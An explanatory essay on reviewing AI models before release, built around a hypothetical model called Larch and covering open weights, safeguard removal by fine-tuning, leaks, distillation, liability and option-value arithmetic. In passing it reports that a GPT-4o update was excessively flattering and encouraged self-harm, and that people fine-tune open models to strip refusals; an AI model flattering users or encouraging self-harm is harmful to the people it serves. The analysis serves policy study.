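# Review of AI Models Before Release When Harms Cannot Be Recalled

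## What is released, and what it means to review it first

Prior review of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking an AI model, or something a model has produced, before it leaves its maker's control. The result can delay, change or stop the release. US regulators have long reviewed new medicines and aircraft designs this way. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether and how to do such reviews, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether that should change. Much of the disagreement is about publishing a model's files for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

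### Weights, and who holds them

The developer publishes a very long list of numbers. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the numbers, called weights, are the strengths of the connections between units. During training, the developer runs huge numbers of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever its output is wrong. Nearly everything the trained model can do depends on the final weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Making such a model is very expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. The file takes up 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick, and a single high-end chip can run the model.

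With a hosted model, users send requests to a service the developer controls, which runs the model on the developer's computers and sends back the reply but not the model file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists seven levels of access, from models the public cannot use to models published with all their data and code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, identifies making the weights public as the step that matters far more for recall than the others. Until then, a developer can update its filters, cut off a user, watch for misuse or shut the model down, but it can do none of these things to copies people have already downloaded.

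OpenAI has released both hosted models and models that anyone can download. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better one and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

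Developers publish weights anyway, for good reasons. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small firms and poorer countries will only have a model to study and adapt if somebody gives them one. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own machines and keep their data there. People often call such models "open source", though most publishers withhold the training data and code. License terms do little to replace the control that developers lose by publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that their license forbade.

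### What travels with a download

Suppose a company has just trained a model, Larch, that is good at chemistry and at finding flaws in software. The company wants to publish the weights.

Anyone who downloads Larch can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might use a few thousand radiology reports to make it a better assistant for radiologists. Someone else might use examples of the model answering requests it had previously refused, and get a version that no longer refuses. The procedure is the same, and neither user needs the company's permission. Some hosted services also sell fine-tuning, but the developer runs the process and can inspect it.

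Before training Larch, the company removed passages about weapons from the data. It also trained the model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents. These are internal safeguards because they shape the model's weights. On its own hosted service, the company also runs external safeguards, which sit outside the model on the company's servers: one program reads each request and blocks dangerous ones, another reads the replies, new customers must prove their identity, and staff check the logs for signs of misuse.

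A download contains the weights, so it includes the model's internal safeguards but not the external ones. The company could add its filter program to the download, but a user who doesn't want a filter won't run it. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it warned that other developers would in some contexts have to rebuild the protections included in its own hosted products.

Internal safeguards are released with the model, but they do not necessarily last. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so defenders can only aim to make the job laborious. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes, and standard tests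 often missed the weakening.

Tamper resistance is how well safeguards survive deliberate changes to a model's weights, and it varies with the safeguarding method. A model that never saw dangerous material has less dangerous knowledge to recover than one that learned the material and was then trained to withhold it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering the training data makes models about ten times more resistant to tampering than defenses added after training, though it may reduce useful abilities. Casper and colleagues report clear successes in using filtering to reduce models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but also one attempt, on gpt-oss, where it was ineffective.

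### Models and single acts

A release puts something beyond the control of whoever produced it. The thing released can be a whole model or a single output, such as an answer to a user or code that goes into a product. It can also be an action, since many models now work as agents, which are software that pursues a goal by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a company's payment system.

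The two kinds of release differ for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw the model but not what it has already said and done. When OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o, people had already read the messages that the faulty version sent. Some acts are far easier to reverse than others (a bank can often return a payment), but the general point holds for Larch. The company cannot recall Larch's replies even if it keeps the model hosted, and if it publishes the weights, it also cannot recall the model or any reply that a copy gives.

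### Five forms of review, from weakest to strongest

The forms of prior review differ mainly in how far the result binds the developer.

| Form of review | What it requires for Larch | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment | The company tests Larch, both as built and with its safeguards stripped out, and makes up its mind | The company |
| Voluntary outside testing | The company chooses to lend Larch to outside testers before publishing | The company, with better information |
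| Mandatory testing without a veto | The company must complete certain tests and give an authority the results before publishing | The company, once it has done the tests |
| Licensing | The company must apply, submit evidence and wait for approval | The authority |
| Check on each act | Someone must place a check between Larch and the world that clears each output or action | Whoever runs the check, one act at a time |

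A developer's own assessment can be serious work. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. An internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this version fell short of the level the company classes as "High" capability. OpenAI also compared the result with open-weight models already available and found that on most of the tests at least one of them came close. But OpenAI set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the outcome, and it also wanted to release the model. A less careful company can skip such an assessment. Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta released what were then its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

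Outside testers bring independence and sometimes knowledge that the developer lacks, including classified knowledge. The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under a voluntary arrangement, outside testers have no power over whether a model is released. The executive order in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up voluntary early access for the government and adds that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

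The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is close to the third form. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, and on what it has done about them, before putting the model on the market. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the process behind that report as going well beyond existing industry practice. The company does not have to wait for approval. For Larch, officials would know what the tests had found before the model could be downloaded. If they objected, the company could still publish, but their warning would be on record.

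Under the first three forms, Larch is released unless its developer holds it back, whereas licensing requires an authority to approve the release first. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable models, uses "approval regulation" to mean that a firm cannot legally market a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it, based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. A regulator that must object quickly or lose its chance has much less power than one that can wait until it is satisfied. The first US law to require evidence of safety for new drugs, in 1938, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse one. Congress extended that to 180 days in 1962, and reviews now take six to ten months.

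Licensing can also apply before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a license to deploy a model from a license to develop it. One reason it gives for the second is that someone could steal or leak the weights before the developer decides whether to release them. It would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

Unlike the other forms, the fifth reviews individual acts. A check on each act (a pre-effect check) examines what Larch has produced before it affects anyone else. It is the strongest form in the sense that nothing gets out without passing, however good or bad the earlier tests were. But like all external safeguards, it works only if whoever runs the model keeps it in place. The company can make the check unavoidable on the hosted Larch, but people who download Larch can choose whether to use it, and those most worth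 checking will not. The check therefore gives little protection once the weights are public, and any review meant to bind every user of an open-weight model has to happen before publication.

### The alternative of acting afterwards

The usual alternative to all five forms is to respond after the release or the harm. A court can award damages, a website can take a file down and a developer can issue a patch. Under the EU's AI law, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). An advantage of these remedies is that they respond to harms that have occurred, whereas a reviewer has to predict harm and will sometimes delay or block a model that would have hurt nobody.

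Suppose a researcher discovers, six months after release, that Larch can guide a beginner through making a dangerous toxin. If Larch is hosted, the company can block such requests the same afternoon. If it is open-weight, the company can ask Hugging Face and other sites to remove the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The company can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. A victim can sue, and money may compensate for some losses.

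*Certified Safe* describes an urgent recall of a physical product. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, to pharmacies around the United States. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to find it, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last 234 gallons.

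Each bottle those inspectors seized left one fewer in circulation, but deleting a copy of a model's weights achieves nothing comparable if another copy survives, because its owner can make more. Massengill had reviewed its product before release. Its laboratory checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance and cleared it, but nobody tested whether it was toxic. A review before release is only as good as its tests, whether a company laboratory or a licensing authority conducts it.

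Review and remedy can also be combined, as when the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approving them. So the choice for Larch is mainly how much has to happen before the weights are released. Permanence alone isn't enough to justify review, since a mailed letter can't be recalled either, and hardly anyone would want an official to read it first. The question is when irreversibility justifies checking something beforehand, and who should then have the power to block it.

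## What cannot be recalled, and how that is assessed

People who call the release of an AI model irreversible can mean that nobody can withdraw the model, that nobody can repair the harm it does, or that whoever chose to release it cannot reverse that decision. Each can happen without the others, but they are easy to treat as one problem because publishing the weights of a dangerous model can cause all three at once.

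Suppose the company keeps Larch hosted and lets it send email. One night Larch emails a customer a bill for ten times the right amount. The company cannot unsend the email, but it can refund the money and take away Larch's email access the next morning.

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but any harm the update had already caused could have been permanent. If a user had followed its encouragement to self-harm, restoring the older version would not have healed the injury.

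A decision can also be irreversible when the developer has never released the model's weights. Developers routinely shut down hosted models. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software projects cope with these shutdowns, reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days for its public ones. If a developer then deleted its last copy of the weights, it could never bring the old model back, though its customers might be happy with the replacement. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, so it can still reverse a shutdown.

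Publishing a model's weights is permanent, because reversing the decision later has little effect. Whether any harm is also permanent depends on what the model can do. For example, a model that transcribes speech badly cannot be recalled once published, but it may never hurt anybody.

### The one-way asymmetry

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open-weight releases as "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights it has already released. They do not oppose openness, and one of the two organizations behind the framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.

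The company could therefore host Larch for six months and then publish it, but it could not do these things in the reverse order. Hosting first has option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open. Waiting also does some harm, since a laboratory that needed to modify Larch this spring would lose time it cannot recover, but the company can end the wait at any time.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, which differ in how far OpenAI could reverse them. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o without users having to do anything. With gpt-oss-120b, it could at most have stopped offering the file. Casper and colleagues do not allege that gpt-oss-120b had a fault like GPT-4o's, so the comparison concerns OpenAI's power to act, not the harm either model did.

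A developer can lose the ability to recall one copy of a model while keeping it for others, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes basing access to a model on its capabilities. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was able to disable its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide after a US export order in June 2026. A developer could not have done this with models whose weights it had published.

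### What an assessor can ask

Irreversibility comes in degrees. If a hundred known universities held the only copies of a model, its developer would have a fair chance of getting most of the copies deleted. An assessor therefore learns less from asking whether a release can be reversed than from asking how much of the access and harm someone could still prevent afterward, how quickly, and at what cost.

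Part of the assessment is establishing how many copies exist and who holds them. The usual evidence is download counts, which are unreliable. One person can download a file many times, automated systems may download it again for each new machine, and copies passed between colleagues aren't counted. People can also fake the numbers. In 2026 a malicious imitation of an OpenAI model showed about 244,000 downloads on Hugging Face within 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a suspicion that the figure was inflated to make the file look trustworthy. Researchers can sometimes identify a model's descendants by comparing weights, but Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Copies on private disks would still be missing. Because one surviving copy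 is enough to prevent a full recall, the exact number matters less for recall than for estimating how many people use the model.

Delisting a model means removing it from the sites that host it. How much this helps depends on who is likely to do the harm. Suppose delisting cuts the number of people who obtain Larch next month from 1,000 to 50. That removes most of the danger if it comes from hundreds of casual users, but one group determined to make a toxin would probably still be among the 50.

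An assessor also needs to know who owns or can rent hardware able to run the model. The assessment should cover the next several years, since the file does not expire.

Updates can greatly reduce accidents but do little to reduce deliberate misuse, because users decide whether to install them. A hospital that runs Larch will want a version without a known security flaw, at least if it knows that the product it bought contains Larch, but someone who writes malware with Larch has every reason to keep the old version.

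Whether anyone can see misuse or trace it afterwards depends partly on who runs the model. The host of a model can read its logs, but the publisher of a model has no logs for the copies that other people run. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signs instead, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted services. Developers can also plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model or its output. According to Casper and colleagues, common modifications such as fine-tuning or compressing the model can make current watermarks undetectable.

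Whether victims can be fully compensated depends on the injury, since money can replace a stolen deposit but not a life, and on whether someone is liable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. Victims may therefore go uncompensated even for losses that money could repair.

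### When a publisher takes a model down

In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, which turns text into long recordings with several speakers. On September 5, Microsoft (2025) wrote in the project's public notes that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent and had removed the speech-generating code. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a public copy on Hugging Face, includes that code, restored from a community version. Microsoft had chosen the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software, so the people who made these copies already had its permission.

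Deleting a released model quickly does not reliably stop it from spreading. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The researchers had not run the test, so nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

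Users of model-sharing sites commonly copy models in this way. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that models whose safeguards had been deliberately weakened were repackaged an average of 2.4 times each, so versions remained available after the original disappeared. Another site, Pirate Face, offers models as torrents, which are files that users' computers pass directly to one another. A torrent still works after a hosting company delists the model, but only while somebody keeps sharing the file, so the site's advertised claim that nobody can ever take its models down is overstated.

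Delisting may still reduce casual access. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 add-on files that reproduced real people's likenesses on Civitai, a site for sharing image-making tools. Civitai later banned such content, and about 5,000 of the banned files reportedly moved to Hugging Face, the most obvious alternative. If the two figures are comparable, most of the files did not reappear there, which made them harder to find. But the figures come from different investigations, and nobody knows how many files went to smaller sites or were already on private disks.

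Hugging Face's removals have been patchy. It deleted some tools for making fake nudes after press investigations, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that the site still hosted many others. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes a similar pattern with models marketed for hacking. He also notes that determined criminals can strip out safeguards themselves, but that is different from offering everybody a model with the safeguards already removed. Patchy removal is weak evidence about what thorough removal would achieve, though most of the effect would still be on people who are not trying very hard.

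### Leaks and thefts

A model can become public without its developer deciding to publish it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights as a torrent. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Meta had chosen an arrangement between hosting the models and publishing them openly, which worked only as long as everyone with a copy kept to the terms.

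Theft can be harder to deal with than a public leak. After the LLaMA leak, Meta and outside researchers knew what was in circulation, but a thief has reason to keep quiet. There might be only one stolen copy, and the developer might not know that it exists or where it is. The developer could not ask a site to delist the copy, and the thief would not install the developer's updates. A small number of copies therefore does not mean that a release is easy to reverse.

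The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. In October 2026 Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open models for its customers, disclosed a break-in. It has since revealed that the intruders also viewed some customers' unfinished weights, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Viewing weights is not the same as taking them, but the break-in shows that the security of a customer's weights depends on the companies it hires to handle them.

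### A model that few people can run

A model with a trillion weights, compressed as much as gpt-oss-120b, would take up about 520 gibibytes. That would nearly fill the memory of a server with eight H100 chips, and few people have such a server. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

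Releasing a model is less harmful in the short run if many users lack the hardware to run it. Some control may also remain, because those users would have to rent hardware from cloud companies, which could refuse to run the model if they recognized it.

The hardware needed to run a model limits only its use, though, and that limit weakens with time. Users can quantize a model, storing each weight less precisely to shrink the file, usually with some loss of quality. The hardest work also needs doing only once. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves. Those people would still need a machine that can run it, but if hardware keeps getting cheaper, more of them will have one each year. An assessor who counts only the people able to use the model today will overestimate how contained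 the release is.

### Abilities copied from a hosted model

A developer can also lose control of its model's capabilities even if the weights stay secure. In a process called distillation, someone else sends the hosted model thousands of requests, saves the replies and trains another model to give similar ones.

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University openly used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them, all for less than $600. OpenAI shut down the original model in January 2024, but this did not affect Stanford's model or the 52,000 examples, which the group had published.

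A model distilled from another model's replies is usually an imperfect copy, because it learns only from what those replies show. It is also hard to trace, because tools that compare weights work best on models that share an ancestor, and a distilled model may not share one with the original. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have neglected methods for matching models of different designs, although one recent technique that does not need access to the weights might help.

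Hosting a model keeps its weights under the developer's control but gives the developer weaker control over its abilities. The developer can watch for suspicious volumes of requests and cut off the sender. But once the sender has saved enough replies to train a copy, shutting down the hosted model won't stop them from making or using it.

### One image, sent to one person

Suppose a student uses an AI tool to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and sends it to one friend. This can do permanent harm, even though most of the tests above would rate it easy to reverse because only two people have the picture, the friend knows who sent it, and deleting it takes seconds. The friend has already seen the picture. The classmate cannot verify that both copies are gone and may wonder for years who else has one. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to whether harm is permanent, since even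 a model with millions of copies may do none.

Transformer reports that sharing such images without consent is illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that creating them is illegal in the UK and some US states. A court can punish the sender and perhaps award the classmate money, but it cannot make the friend forget the picture.

The tool may well be hosted. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that in June 2026 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, asked popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face's cloud service to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven of the top nine did. The nonprofit then put up its own tool, which recorded requests but made no images. Within a week it received 1,081 submissions, 73 percent of them sexual. Only 3 percent of the tools the nonprofit audited had any output moderation.

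Hugging Face can reconsider its decision to host a tool and switch it off on its own service at any time, but neither step helps anyone whose picture a user has already sent.

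## Why irreversibility is a reason to check first

Someone can accept that published weights never come back and still oppose reviewing them first. It takes four more claims to get from permanence to review. For Larch, the whole argument has five premises:

1. Once the company publishes Larch's weights, it cannot undo the release.
2. If Larch proves dangerous, later remedies will not repair the harm.
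3. A check before release can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.
4. The reviewer will act on the result.
5. The harm that the review avoids exceeds the cost of the delay.

If all five premises hold, somebody should check Larch before the company publishes it. The surviving copies of VibeVoice, WizardLM 2 and LLaMA support the first premise. The third depends on how accurate the tests are, and the fourth on who reviews the model and what they stand to gain, so both need evidence about real tests and reviewers. This section examines the second and fifth, which concern remedies and costs. Economists and lawyers studied these long before anyone published a language model, mostly in relation to accidents, pollution and logging.

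### Whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. So the fact that money cannot bring back the dead does not by itself settle the second premise for the worst harms. If the prospect of lawsuits made every developer as careful as a good regulator would make them, review would add little.

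Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks deterrence is a large part of the justification for liability, because insurance can compensate victims far more cheaply. His *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine which approach controls a risk better: whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, whether the regulator or the injurer knows more about the risk, and how much each system costs to run. A formal model in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how the first two can weaken deterrence. Society wants a company to minimize the cost of its precautions plus the harm it can expect to cause. The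 company instead minimizes the cost of its precautions plus what it expects to pay:

chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose publishing Larch could lead to a disaster costing $10 billion. The company has $1 billion, and there is a one-in-five chance that victims will successfully sue it. If the disaster happens, the company can expect to pay $200 million, or 2 percent of the harm, and it will take only the precautions that this smaller amount justifies. Courts can correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages, so that if only one injurer in five pays, it pays five times the harm. But here that would be $50 billion, which the company couldn't pay because it has only $1 billion.

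How much a lack of assets weakens deterrence depends on who does the harm. The largest developers could pay for a great deal of harm, but start-ups and universities publish weights too, and the person who strips out Larch's safeguards to make a toxin may own almost nothing. One standard response is to hold liable someone else who has some control over the injurer. Lawmakers could make the company liable for what other people do with Larch, and the liability terms in pending bills could affect that choice. But the company loses its control over those people when they download the model, so it could respond only by testing more beforehand or by not publishing. This kind of liability would therefore work mainly by pushing the company to do its own review.

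Those who cause harm avoid being sued when victims cannot trace the harm to them, or when it is spread over so many people that nobody has much reason to sue. Shavell's examples are health and environmental risks. Open-weight models resemble pollution in that their harms are hard to trace, since the publisher has no logs for copies that other people run. A firm hit by malware would rarely learn which model helped write it, let alone who ran the model.

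Unequal knowledge does not clearly favor review. Liability leaves decisions about precautions to the company, which usually knows most about its own product. The regulator in Shavell's model cannot see each company's circumstances and has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. The company that trained Larch knows it better than any official does. But a government may know things about nerve agents that it will not tell the company. Shavell extends the model to this kind of case and finds that regulation can correct for dangers that companies underestimate. A review that tests each AI model separately also avoids the problem of a single standard, though it costs more.

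Liability is cheaper to run than review, at least for models that are very unlikely to hurt anyone. Court cases arise only after something has gone wrong, whereas a reviewer would have to examine harmless models along with dangerous ones.

Shavell concludes that using both regulation and liability is usually best, provided the threat of a lawsuit keeps some of its force. The regulator can then require less than it would alone, because the riskier companies will do more than it requires to avoid paying damages. If the threat is weak enough, liability adds nothing and regulation has to provide all the protection.

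The second premise therefore mostly holds for deliberate misuse of open weights and for disasters that cost more than the developer owns, but it is doubtful for ordinary accidents. If a hospital misreads a scan with Larch, the patient knows whom to sue, and the hospital probably has insurance. Liability gives that hospital a good reason to be careful, whether it downloaded Larch or uses a hosted version. Liability does much less to deter a stranger who makes a toxin with a downloaded copy, because the stranger may be impossible to find and unable to pay.

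### What waiting is worth

The fifth premise compares the harm avoided with what is lost by delay. Economists worked out how to make that comparison for decisions that cannot be reversed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If the authorities preserve the forest this year, they can still clear it next year, but they cannot undo clearing it. Suppose they will know more by next year about how much people value the forest. If they allow logging now, they lose the chance to use that knowledge, and this loss is easy to miss. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974).

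Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version of the mathematics. There are two periods, and the uncertainty disappears at the start of the second. One way to value waiting is to average the possible future benefits of each choice and take the better average. Fisher admits to having done this, along with generations of other analysts. It undervalues waiting, because the authorities will see which outcome has occurred before they choose. The right method takes the better choice under each outcome and averages those:

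option value = average of the best choices − best of the average choices

The result doesn't depend on disliking risk. It is never negative, since someone who knows the outcome can always do what they would have done without knowing it, but it can be zero. According to the OECD, a policy advisory body of mostly rich countries, this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the company holds Larch back for six months and nobody tests it or learns anything relevant, the wait has no option value, however permanent the release would be. The argument therefore supports a review much more than a pause.

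Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone cut down the forest. But AI developers learn some things only by releasing a model. Outside evaluators found GPT-4o's flattery after OpenAI had released the update, and nobody can fully predict what millions of people will try. If releasing Larch's weights were the only way to find out whether they were dangerous, the company would learn nothing by holding them back.

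A developer can often learn in stages, though. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model. Security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then more users got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could learn from each earlier stage while it was still free to stop. Hosting won't show a developer everything people would do with weights they can modify, but it shows more than not releasing the model at all.

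### A worked example

Suppose that publishing Larch brings benefits (B) worth 20. There is also a one-in-ten chance (p) that Larch is dangerous, in which case it does harm (L) worth 150 as well. A review costs 2 (d), including the benefits people lose while they wait. The numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.

Publishing at once has an expected value of B − pL, or 20 − 15 = 5. Since this is positive, publishing is the right choice if no better information is available. A perfect review would let the company publish Larch only if it were safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 after the review's cost of 2. The option value is 13, because an informed choice is worth 18 on average and the best uninformed choice is worth 5. Subtracting the cost of the review leaves a gain of 11.

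Real tests miss some dangerous models and stop some safe ones. Let s be the share of dangerous models that the review catches and f the share of safe models that it wrongly stops. The value of reviewing is then:

(1 − p)(1 − f)B + p(1 − s)(B − L) − d

The first part is the benefit from safe models that pass, and the second is the net loss from dangerous models that pass.

| What the company does | Dangerous models caught (s) | Safe models wrongly stopped (f) | Expected value |
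|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | None | None | 5 |
| Uses a perfect review | 100% | 0% | 16 |
| Uses a fair review | 60% | 20% | 7.2 |
| Uses a poor review | 40% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Publishes first, with recall possible | None | None | 17 |

The poor review is worse than no review, even though the release is just as permanent and the danger just as great. With these numbers, reviewing is better than publishing at once only if 13s is greater than 18f + 2, where s is the share of dangerous models the test catches and f is the share of safe models it wrongly stops. For example, a test that catches half of the dangerous models must wrongly stop fewer than a quarter of the safe ones to be worth using. The case for review therefore depends heavily on how accurate the tests are in practice.

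In the last row, the company can recall a dangerous Larch after a net loss of only 10. Publishing first is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, which is more than even the perfect review is worth. The perfect review would be better only if the loss exceeded 20. A developer that can withdraw a hosted model before it does much damage may therefore do better to launch the model and watch it closely.

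The answer also depends on the chance of danger. If that chance is below about 1.5 percent, even a perfect test is not worth its cost of 2, which is a good reason to let most models through without a heavy review. If it is 20 percent, publishing at once has an expected value of −10, so the company should not publish Larch without a test. A perfect review would raise the expected value to 14 and make it reasonable to release Larch if it passes.

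The calculation includes everyone's gains and losses, but the company may count only its own. Suppose it receives the whole benefit of 20 and expects to pay 2 percent of any harm, as in the lawsuit example. Publishing at once is worth 19.7 to the company, compared with 16 for a perfect review, so it would skip a review that is worth 11 to society. The fifth premise can therefore be true even if the developer has no reason to act on it. This is the main reason to consider a reviewer other than the developer.

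Nobody knows the values of p and L for a new model. L should include only the harm that Larch adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Some people will also object to putting a death and a commercial benefit on the same scale. The example helps show which facts would change the decision, but not what those facts are.

### Paying to keep the choice open

Governments often have to decide without good estimates of the danger. For such cases, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators facing an irreversible loss of unknown size or likelihood should be willing to give something up to remain able to prevent it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The premium can be a delay or an inconvenience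 instead of money.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, finds the same idea in the US National Environmental Policy Act. Before a federal agency builds a road through an untouched area, it has to describe any resources that the project would irreversibly use up. Courts have insisted that the agency do this early enough to affect the decision. The law requires this description but does not forbid the road, so it is closer to mandatory testing of models than to licensing them.

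The principle is weaker than its name suggests. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions. The harm must also be serious, and how much to spend on precautions depends on the details. The principle gives a government a reason to spend something on checking Larch even if nobody can put a number on the danger, but it doesn't justify unlimited delay.

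Sunstein's main case is climate change, where waiting for better evidence can itself be reckless because greenhouse gases build up in the meantime. Publishing weights is simpler in this respect, because the company can study Larch without taking the irreversible step.

### When any one of several developers can decide

Suppose four companies face this decision instead of one, and each has trained a model with the same dangerous ability. If three decide against publishing and the fourth publishes, the ability becomes public and the restraint of the other three achieves very little.

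*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why companies would publish models too often even if they all cared only about the common good. Each company estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The most optimistic company therefore decides for everyone, and the more companies there are, the more likely at least one is far too optimistic.

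Suppose the true value of publishing is −1 and the errors in each company's estimate of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single company would wrongly publish about 16 percent of the time. With four companies, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 percent, and with ten it is about 82 percent. The companies in this model are not greedy or biased, so commercial pressure to publish would make the problem worse. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is milder if others can undo the action, although they may waste effort doing so, but other companies cannot undo the publication of model weights.

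One remedy is for each company to set a higher threshold for publishing. If the true values of possible releases vary around zero about as much as the companies' errors in estimating them, each of two companies should publish only when its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above 1. The companies could also take a majority vote or defer to an institution that decides for all of them. A single reviewing authority would be such an institution, but only for the developers it governs. If every country deferred to its own regulator, the most permissive country would decide for the rest.

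The curse also works in reverse. If each of several reviewers can veto a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and too many good models stay unpublished. The argument therefore supports making one joint decision rather than giving each reviewer a veto.

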